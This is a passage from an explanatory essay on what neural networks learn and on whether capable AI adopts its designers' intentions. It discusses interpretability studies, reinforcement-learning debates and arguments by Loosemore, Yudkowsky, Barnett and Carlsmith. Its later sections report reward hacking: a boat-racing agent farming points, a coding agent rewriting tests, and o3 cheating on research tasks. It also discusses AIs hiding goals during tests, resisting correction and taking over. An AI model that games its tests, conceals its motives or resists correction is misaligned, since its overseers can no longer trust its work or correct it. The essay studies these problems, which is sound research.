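They also traced how the procedure developed. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the rotation method while it still held the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after weight decay had removed those answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure towards small weights, grokking did not occur. Feedback alone was not enough to select the procedure, because the memorised answers were already right on every training pair. This supports the idea that limited capacity favours reuse. However, the task was perfectly regular, and the network saw almost a third of all possible cases, which no language model could do with text.

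Later work complicated the claim that there is one such procedure. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some networks average the two points on the circle (the "pizza" method) instead of adding their angles (the "clock" method). The midpoint lies in the right direction, at half the total angle, but it is close to the centre when the numbers are on opposite sides, which makes the signal weak. They also found networks that used both methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in a network similarly narrows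 down the possible answers, and the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions on the clock.

Two networks can therefore share a procedure but differ in its details, so whether training finds "the same" solution depends on how much detail is compared. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the formulas for the clock account for 81% of the variation in a purely pizza computation, so a good fit to those formulas is weak evidence that a network uses the clock rather than the pizza. Measuring whether the score depends on the distance between the two inputs separates them much better, and by that measure all the networks in the study used the clock.

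### Orbits without gravity

A larger network gave a less encouraging result. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would go next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. All the motion came from Newton's law of gravity,

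F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between a planet and its sun, G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

If the network used this law to predict orbits, a little further training should have taught it to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that described its output. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One depended on a single mass and not on distance. The program found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the masses, velocities and relative positions as input.

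The same team found similar gaps with the board game Othello. They trained a transformer on lists of moves, and its preferred next move was legal about 90% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on small sets of random yes-or-no labels, with one label for each board position. If the network tracked the board, it should have made the same prediction for two games that reached the same position. It did so 70% of the time, no more often than a transformer that had never seen Othello. When the researchers fine-tuned models to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The models seemed to have learned just enough about the board to do the task they had trained on.

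Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to how the positions entered the network. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, the network's internal map of space was too rough for it to calculate distances well. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs so that the network would learn to tolerate its own errors. Its predictions improved, but it still did not learn gravity. Its activations encoded the dimensions of each orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, which suggests that it had learned to describe orbits as ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did decades before Newton explained them.

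Forces appeared in the network's activations only when Liu and colleagues restricted its input to the last two positions. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because they give the planet's velocity, and gravity determines how the velocity changes. A simple readout of the activations accounted for 99.9% of the variation in force, compared with about 90% when the network received 100 positions. But the network given 100 positions predicted more accurately, so the feedback favoured fitting ellipses over calculating gravity. Every sun in these simulations had the same mass, which makes the force easier to find than in Vafa's simulations.

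Fitting an ellipse is one compact method that works for any planet around a single sun, not a collection of unrelated tricks. It is a shortcut only relative to other tasks, such as calculating forces or predicting motion around two suns. How general a procedure training finds therefore depends partly on what the training tasks require, and predicting simple orbits requires very little.

The orbit results do not contradict the theorem about general agents, because "world model" has a different meaning in each paper. Richens and colleagues use the term for an accurate estimate of the next state, which the orbit network has. Vafa and colleagues look for a network that represents the masses, velocities and forces behind the motion and uses them on new tasks.

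### Two skulls

Two networks can also behave identically but work very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which of 15 variations they liked, with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues successfully trained the second by gradient descent to copy the first one's output.

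The evolved network represents the skull's symmetry in its early layers and uses it for both sides of the face. Changing one weight can open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. The trained network builds the left and right sides through separate computations, which become symmetrical only in the last layer, and changing any of its weights distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation", meaning that the network represents one idea in several disconnected pieces (fractured) and that a change to one thing disturbs others that should be independent (entangled). They suspect that large models have it too, and that it makes them worse at generalising, creating and continuing to learn.

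Kumar and colleagues take their language-model example from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Asked to total 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it answered 9 in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly answered 10 every time. A single procedure for adding would give the same total whatever the objects were. Newer models rarely make such mistakes, but Kumar and colleagues reply that the trained network's skull also looks perfect, and that good behaviour can hide any amount of disorder inside a network.

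The skull experiment is weak evidence about language models. The network was trained on every point in the picture, so it never faced an unfamiliar input, and it had only one task, so nothing rewarded it for finding a reusable method. Kumar and colleagues offer their hypothesis to start a discussion and do not claim that gradient descent always has this effect. But the experiment does show that a network can perform well even when its internal organisation is poor.

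### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Addition in a full-sized language model provides some evidence for both general procedures and shortcuts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a copy of the model out of components that are easier to interpret, traced which ones affected the answer, and checked the results by changing activations in the original model.

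To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and components that work like a small look-up table turn a 6 and a 9 into an answer ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the correct sum, so the model only has to compute the last digit exactly.

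Someone who thinks networks learn shortcuts can point to the memorised table and the rough guess, neither of which is how schools teach addition. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

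Someone who thinks networks learn procedures can point to how widely the model uses the same components. The component for 6 and 9 was also active in a list of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It was active in academic citations too. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing this component with the one for 9 and 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998. The component works even in texts that do not look like arithmetic, whereas GPT-3's sums seemed to depend on what it was counting.

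Other language models also reuse their arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and proposed that they add with the clock method. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a single addition mechanism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that handles sums, weekdays and months. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. It represents 14 as positions on several circles, which encode, for example, that the number is even and that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 or 10. When the experimenters shifted the result along all these circles, the model named a different month. But they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling,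 but incomplete."

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to speaking of "the" addition circuit, since each of these examples is several mechanisms working together. On that reading, procedures and shortcuts differ in degree. A few partial rules, even crude ones, are a procedure for most purposes if they work together reliably and apply to any kind of quantity.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

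These examples mostly concern what networks learn by predicting. A policy-gradient update can only strengthen what a model already tries, so many researchers doubt that reinforcement learning creates new abilities at all. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

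A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and a 99% chance in 256.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up when both had many attempts, and solved some problems that the trained models never did. Yue and colleagues concluded that every line of reasoning the trained models used was "already present in the base model."

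For example, suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt, and training raises the first chance to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, while the average chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts falls from 96% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

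Several results from 2026 agree with those of Yue and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. (The drop may be a single problem, since those fractions fit 20 and 19 problems out of 30.) *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved 23.5% of them on the first sampled attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts.

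*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 20 released models. It splits their gains on physics and mathematics problems into three parts. A model can improve because it finishes within the token limit more often, because it is more reliable on problems it could already solve, or because it solves problems that were out of reach. Yang counted a problem as out of reach if the original model failed it eight times in a row. This can overcount such problems, because a model with a 5% chance per attempt fails eight times in a row two-thirds of the time. Even by this count, reinforcement learning rarely enabled a model to solve problems that had been out of reach. A human checked a random sample of new steps from physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and nine out of ten of the confirmed steps also appeared somewhere in the original models' attempts.

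Other researchers found lasting gains. According to *Steepest Paths First* (2026), the ProRL study trained a model for longer and on more kinds of task, and reported that pass@k kept improving. In 2025 Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if a judge also accepted the reasoning, and the gains again persisted. *Steepest Paths First* shows how much checking the reasoning can matter. Before reinforcement learning, its model answered 48% of a set of hard problems correctly at least once, but gave valid reasoning for only 16%. Training raised the second figure to 52%. However, the paper describes the 16% as a suppressed baseline, and still concludes that training mainly made the model reliable on problems it could already solve.

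Right answers with bad reasoning are common when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large, because each attempt is another chance to guess correctly. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing finds it at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Counting only final answers can therefore make an untrained model look more capable than it is. Having a judge check the reasoning corrects for this, but the judge can also make mistakes.

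The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on a model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a partly pretrained model, both directly and after fine-tuning on examples. Direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Learning from a score therefore does not inevitably cause the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues observed.

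Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. In the experiments, small language models had to combine simple operations they had learned. Some could carry out every operation reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reinforce. A model with a 30% chance of choosing the right operation at each of ten steps will choose all ten correctly only about six times in a million attempts. After modest training on worked combinations, these models sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

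*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses the same idea to extend what a model can do. The method finds problems at the edge of the model's ability, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose in several families of models, but the teacher supplied some of the new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that when reinforcement learning does lead to new abilities, they should be attributed to the whole setup, including any search, tools or new information, and not to the reward signal alone.

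Much of this dispute depends on the choice of k, the number of attempts the model is allowed. A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts even a very poor one would eventually write any proof. Saying that an ability was "already present in the base model" is therefore informative only if k is limited. A limit of 256 is reasonable for asking whether further training could find something to reinforce, but it is much less informative about what the model can do for a user who needs one good answer and cannot check 256.

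Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. If the original model could already do every step, Yue and colleagues could fairly say that training had added no new reasoning, even though the model can now do a job it almost always failed at before. The evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning as usually practised mostly improves reliability. It does not show that this gain is minor, or that longer training on more varied tasks would have the same limit.

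### Tests that could separate the views

A network with a general procedure and one with a collection of shortcuts can both score perfectly on familiar tasks, so a test has to change the task to tell them apart. Replacing pencils with chickens in a word problem changes the surface but not the arithmetic. This should barely affect a network with a general procedure, while one that relies on shortcuts should fail on some versions with no obvious pattern. Adding a second sun to an orbit problem changes the problem itself, so a network that fits ellipses should fail, while one that calculates forces at least has the right starting point.

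High scores on new tasks are good evidence of general ability, but not of what produced it. The ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, combine familiar parts in new ways, so a model with enough partial rules might solve them without a general procedure. Researchers have more control with invented tasks like Qu's, because they know which operations and combinations a model has practised. They could test the model on combinations longer than any in training and compare it with the original model at several values of k, counting only attempts with valid reasoning.

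*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two networks may agree on all observed data and still respond differently when someone intervenes on them. This is why it helps to look inside. Finding a quantity in the activations, such as the force on a planet, doesn't show that the network uses it. Removing or replacing the relevant part shows whether the answer depends on it, as it did for the rotating network and for the component that added 6 and 9. Such work is slow, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

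Inspecting a network is most convincing when it predicts mistakes that nobody has seen yet. If Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, a bad estimate should produce answers that are wrong by ten but still end in the right digit. These errors should be too high in some cases and too low in others, and they should occur even in sums like 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. If a network used the school method and sometimes failed to carry, its wrong answers would always be too low, and it would not make this mistake in sums without a carry.

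## Whether a capable system would understand and adopt its designers' intentions

A network that can add any two numbers has learned what its training examples had in common. Designers hope that a system rewarded for particular good actions will similarly learn the purpose of those actions and pursue it. People argued about this long before today's language models, often using the example of a machine that is told to make everyone happy and decides to put them all on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Some thought that a machine clever enough to do this could not misunderstand its orders so badly, while others thought it might understand them perfectly and set up the drip anyway.

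### Four achievements

Instructions never spell out everything their author wants. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) quotes an exchange from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. A competent listener would have guessed that the person wanted water to drink.

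Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program's tests pass. The user wants a working program, but the agent could also rewrite the tests. It might succeed in understanding and adopting the user's intention in four ways:

- It represents the intention, so that its activations distinguish a working program from tests that merely pass.
- It states the intention correctly when someone asks.
- The intention moves it. If the agent thought the user wanted something else, it would choose differently, even with the same instruction and the same reward.
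- It acts on the intention in situations unlike its training, for example when the tests are unusually easy to edit and nobody is checking.

An agent can understand its designers' intentions without adopting them. Late in its training, the cheating model that Beigi and colleagues studied knew what a correct program had to do, but that knowledge did not determine its behavior. An agent can also act as intended without adopting the intention. If it cares only about reward, it will do what its user wants for as long as that earns the most reward.

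### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked the scenario in which a machine programmed for kindness drugs everybody. His main target was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for many years. MIRI had suggested that a superintelligence with orders to maximise happiness might rewire people's brains so that they were happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore's argument runs roughly as follows:

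1. A machine too powerful to stop would understand a great deal about the world, including the fact that its own reasoning can go wrong.
2. A plan to drug people by force, over the protests of the machine's own programmers, is overwhelming evidence that something has gone wrong.
3. A machine that went ahead would be treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not.
4. A machine with such a contradiction at its core would have made similar blunders all through its development, and would never have become powerful.

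The last step comes from a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, in which Loosemore says such a machine probably "spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt."

A machine able to outwit everyone would almost certainly know what people mean by happiness. The weak point in Loosemore's argument is the phrase "gone wrong". A reader of the longer version objected that the programmers might define benevolence by some formula, B001, and tell the machine to maximise it. The machine could realise that B001 is not what they meant by benevolence and still maximise it. Loosemore replied that this only repeated the story he had refuted. But the contradiction he describes is between knowing that one's conclusions may be false and acting as if they can't be, and the machine in the objection has no false belief to correct.

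Suppose the machine is 99% sure that its programmers meant flourishing lives, and gives a 1% chance that they meant only pleasure. As pleasure, the drip scores 10 and an ordinary good life scores 7. As flourishing, the drip scores 0 and the good life 10. If the machine is programmed to maximise pleasure, it chooses the drip, however sure it is that its programmers meant something else. If it is programmed to maximise whatever they meant, the drip scores 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.1 and the good life scores 0.01 × 7 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.97, so it chooses the good life. The machine knows the same things in both cases, but its knowledge of the intention affects its choice only if its goal refers to that intention.

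The point about the machine's childhood fails for a similar reason. False beliefs would make a machine worse at almost everything it tried, so its development would probably correct them, but a goal that differs from the designers' intention need not make it worse at chemistry or planning.

Loosemore's case is stronger when he turns to how one might build the machine. He proposes "checking code" that compares each plan with what the programmers say they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had considered something like this and objected that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why it would do that without first checking whether it was allowed to. This is a good reply, because a rule that the machine must ask before it acts is different from a goal of getting as many approvals as possible. But someone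 still has to define what counts as asking, since a machine could describe a terrible plan so attractively that people agree to it.

Loosemore also argues that the drip story assumes an outdated kind of machine, one that stores its goal as a single logical statement and reasons from it rigidly. He describes an alternative that weighs many weak constraints at once, as he thinks people do. Such a system would connect happiness with health, consent, friendship and much else, so a drip that satisfied one of these connections would violate most of the others. A neural network is closer to this system than to the logical machine. Loosemore predicts that a logical machine would detect its flaw and redesign itself along these lines, but that prediction depends on the contradiction he failed to establish.

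*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related argument that language models learn values together with facts, because human writing contains both, and choose each step of an answer for its plausibility in context. The paper concludes that a language model asked to run a paperclip factory has zero probability of proposing human flesh as a raw material. Zero is an exaggeration. Human writing also contains plausible villains, frauds and fanatics, so a plausible step is not always a good one. Later training on scores can also favour steps that few people would approve of, as happened with the cheating programs. The argument gives good reason to expect that a language model will represent human values and usually express them. It gives some reason to expect that these values influence what the model does, but does not show that they outweigh everything else.

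### Goals written before understanding

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave the best-known reply to this line of thought in 2013, after Loosemore had published an earlier version of it. His slogan was that the genie knows but doesn't care. A superintelligence would work out what its makers meant, but its intelligence alone would not make it want that.

A less-quoted part of the reply is about timing. Programmers have to write the machine's first program while the machine is still too simple to understand much. Even the instruction "when you are clever enough to understand what we meant, adopt that as your goal" has to be put into code, and the machine can't yet interpret it charitably. Bensinger writes, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), that "there's no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean". If the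 programmers get the instruction slightly wrong, the machine will later understand the mistake but have no reason to fix it.

Several premises of this argument assume that programmers write the goal in code as an explicit criterion before the machine understands what they mean, and that the machine keeps pursuing exactly that criterion as it grows more capable. None of these assumptions describes a language model. Pretraining gives the model a wide knowledge of human concepts before anyone rewards it for being helpful. Feedback then replaces the written criterion and produces dispositions that nobody has written down and that may not amount to a single goal. Developers can also use one model's understanding to grade the training of the next, which Bensinger's first programmers could not do.

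The distinction between representing an intention and being motivated by it still holds. It never depended on code, and feedback cannot distinguish between two motives that lead to the same outputs in training. The timing problem also remains, in a weaker form. A developer who uses a model's judgement to grade the model's own training has to trust that judgement before knowing what motivates the model.

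### Selection for what scored well

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case for trained systems in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A passage that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* denies any simple relationship between what developers imagine they are ordering and three other things: what the AI gets trained to do, which preferences it develops, and how it fulfils them once it has more power. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, sets out the book's core argument as premises:

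1. Current techniques produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What such an AI would most want is a world with almost nothing in it that people value.
3. A superintelligent AI would be able to take over the world and get what it most wanted.

The claim about strange drives rests largely on an analogy with evolution, which Soares explains in an interview for the podcast Clearer Thinking. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and it gave them a liking for sweet and fatty food, which led them to eat well in their surroundings. The difference between liking sugar and wanting good nutrition hardly mattered until people had the technology to make foods such as Oreos. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, adds that our distant ancestors were about as clever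 as squirrels and could not have understood metabolism or chemistry, so selection gave them tastes instead of a plan to eat well.

People now know what evolution selected them for, and they use contraception anyway. So an agent can understand the process that shaped it and feel no obligation to serve that process's "goal". This one example refutes the idea that understanding a goal must lead to adopting it, but it doesn't show how often other kinds of systems would understand a goal without adopting it.

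Critics dispute the analogy between evolution and training. Pope notes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in species other than humans, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information to the next generation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, of the company Mechanize, point out that evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain comes to contain, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly. On this view, training a network is more like raising a child than like evolving a species. They conclude that "You do get what you train for," because a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

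This objection to the analogy is serious, but much of the argument still holds. Gradient descent had full control over both weights of the network with two cues, and the network still learned to respond mostly to the strong cue, because the examples did not separate them. Finer control lets training fit the examples more exactly, but it adds no information about cases the examples leave open. The child has an advantage here, because adults explain their reasons and correct mistakes over many years in all kinds of situations.

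*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding rather than to natural selection. Unlike nature, breeders have a purpose, and they can discard animals that look right but behave badly. This fits AI developers better, since they inspect their models and change the training when they dislike the result. Breeders can still select only for what they can observe.

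The two sides also disagree about what good behaviour proves. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against concluding that an AI which acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of anybody. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is a little unfair, because the coworker had a human upbringing and nobody selected their brain for handing out cookies. When training has rewarded friendliness, friendly behaviour in similar situations is weak evidence about the motive behind it, and friendly behaviour in situations that training never covered is better evidence. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often count strange behaviour in new situations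 as evidence for their view while ignoring good behaviour in equally new ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that designers need not list every human value. In principle, an AI could have the goal of doing what we mean, like the machine in the numerical example that maximised whatever its programmers had meant. They think present methods are too coarse to produce such a goal, and that such a goal would still leave difficult choices about what "we" and "mean" cover. An AI that wanted to give free people what they want, for example, could grant every request, including a request to destroy humanity.

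### Barnett's argument and the reply

By 2023 people could test GPT-4, which usually did what its users intended and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic.

Barnett's claim concerns what Barnett calls value identification, a problem between getting an AI to understand human values and getting it to care about them. Designers need a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad, and MIRI's researchers had often described this as hard because human values are so complicated. Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it fairly realistic as fictional depictions of AI go. With GPT-4, Barnett argued,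 people could describe an outcome and ask whether it was good. Barnett doesn't claim that MIRI's researchers expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 cares about those values.

The other main example is an older essay, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump that makes any specified result happen. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask the device to move her as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each condition you add still allows some other disaster, and Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

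Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never thought, since 1996, that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict human judgements. He said that making an AI want something is a different task from making it able to predict that people want it. In a note he added to the essay in 2024, he wrote that its point was the complexity of what an AI must be made to want. On his account, complexity still matters because giving an AI a complicated goal is harder and more dangerous than giving it a simple one.

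The reply answers a claim that Barnett had explicitly declined to make, but it also contains an answer to the one Barnett did make, which other people in the discussion brought out. One summarised Barnett's side as saying that the complicated goal now has a very short description, "ask GPT what's good". Another objected that having a machine phone a random stranger and ask would be just as short to describe and would solve nothing. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger lacks context and thinks too slowly to consult about every decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decisions.

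Barnett seems right that something changed. A colleague of Yudkowsky's, whom Barnett quotes, concedes that the two of them did not expect such good language abilities so early. Anyone who thought designers would have to write human values down by hand, or wait for superintelligence to learn them, has reason to be more hopeful. In terms of the four achievements, GPT-4 showed that a system can represent ordinary human judgements and state them on request. Barnett also observed that it generally followed people's intentions, which is some evidence that it acts on them. This evidence cannot show whether those intentions would still guide a more capable system with other options.

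A judge as good as a person is also less reassuring once a powerful system is searching for plans that the judge will accept. Suppose a judge rejects 99% of harmful plans and its mistakes are independent. If the system tries 500 different harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. This danger depends on whether the system looks for such plans, and a system motivated by its designers' intention would have no reason to. A good judge helps developers train and supervise a system, but does not by itself give the system that motivation.

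### Concepts that are present early

Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic, argues that a system's motives depend partly on which concepts it has. Evolution could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because for nearly all of history nobody had the concept. Language models acquire concepts like honesty and helpfulness from human text before the training that most shapes their behaviour. Carlsmith infers that these concepts are more likely to shape the models' motives, but grants that a model can know what honesty means without caring about it.

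The premise about timing has experimental support. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) gave six open language models messages from people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse. The messages came in pairs with the same last sentences, but an earlier clause showed whether the person wanted appreciation or blunt criticism. A simple classifier could distinguish the two requests from the models' activations almost perfectly, even for phrasings it had not seen. It was also 99% accurate on two base models, so these models represented what people wanted before anyone had trained them to follow instructions.

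The same experiment shows that an intention can be represented in a model but have too little influence on its behavior. When the person wanted simple appreciation, a model with 3 billion weights gave it only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The rate rose to 98% when Kwon strengthened a pattern in the model's activations closely tied to the person's intention. An explicit instruction worked about as well. Three of the six models needed little such help. Unwanted advice about a birdhouse has far lower stakes than an AI takeover, but the result is what one would expect if pretraining supplies the concept and something else determines how much it affects behavior.

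It is plausible that concepts learned early shape a system's motives, because starting weights had a similar effect in the network with two cues, which kept relying on the intended cue when earlier training had already favoured it. But human text teaches a language model about flattery, passing inspections and telling a teacher what the teacher wants to hear, as well as about honesty. If graders sometimes reward a pleasing answer over an honest one, the concept of pleasing the grader fits the feedback slightly better than honesty does, and the model learned it just as early. Carlsmith's argument makes good motives more likely than the evolution analogy suggests, but it gives no way to calculate how likely.

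### Motives that need not be exactly right

Carlsmith accepts that AIs may well end up with strange motives, but he disputes that this must be fatal. In his view, an AI needs exactly the right values if it pursues its own long-term goals with enormous power, because a small error in such a goal could lead to a terrible world. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions safely. For these AIs, the most important motives are those that make them refuse to deceive people, to resist shutdown or to seize power.

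Such motives concern actions more than outcomes. A person with a rule against lying won't lie, even if one lie now would prevent five later. Similarly, Carlsmith wants an AI to ask whether an action follows its instructions, and not to scheme for a future containing as much obedience as possible. Loosemore's checking code has the same structure, since it stops a plan without becoming another quantity to maximise.

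Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes no person would make. An AI's idea of honesty could differ from ours in odd cases and still rule out every dangerous action the AI has a chance to take. The tolerable error rate depends partly on how many chances it gets. An AI that refuses each dangerous opportunity with probability 0.9999 has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 independent opportunities. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to restrict what AIs can do as well as shape their motivations.

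He admits that several problems remain. Companies will want AIs that pursue goals over years, and an AI told to make money without breaking the law has a reason to look for the nearest harmful plan that is technically legal. An AI could also behave well in tests to hide what it wants. Strange motives make both problems worse because people will find it harder to predict how the AI will treat an unfamiliar case. The first case that matters may be one that nobody could test beforehand.

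Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction is a better aim for now than one with perfect values. They expect the attempt to fail because letting people change an AI's goals interferes with whatever it is trying to achieve, and a more capable AI will be better at avoiding that interference. Carlsmith is more hopeful, mainly about AIs of intermediate ability that could help with safety research. He still thinks relying on strange motives to restrain AIs cleverer than people would be extremely dangerous, and that anyone forced to try it should move to a safer arrangement as fast as possible.

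## Experiments on knowing an intention and acting on it

If an AI's motives show only in unfamiliar cases, researchers can build such cases. For about a decade, they have put trained agents in situations where the agents can score well without doing what people wanted. The agents in the early experiments had no way to know what people wanted, so their failures are not evidence about their motives.

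### A boat and a coin

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet on average it scored about 20% more than people did. The agent could not have known that it was cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a 2025 article from an organisation that tests advanced AI models, points out that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant it to be played.

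The CoastRunners score was a poor measure of what the designers wanted. In CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles, the measure was right but the agent still learned the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent jumped over obstacles as skilfully as before, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

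Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same rewards in training, as with the two cues that always appeared together, so a more accurate reward could not have helped. Varying the levels did help. The agent went for the coin much more often if the experimenters had placed it at random in even a few per cent of the training levels.

A language model that cheats at a race was trained on thousands of descriptions of races, so ignorance is a less likely explanation. Researchers still have to rule it out in each case.

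### What o3 said about its own cheating

METR ran an early version of OpenAI's o3 on a large set of software tasks and found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs. On a smaller set of AI research tasks, the rate was roughly 30%, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring program may have drawn o3's attention to the program's weaknesses, but the research tasks may also have been harder. METR saw similar behaviour in the released version of o3.

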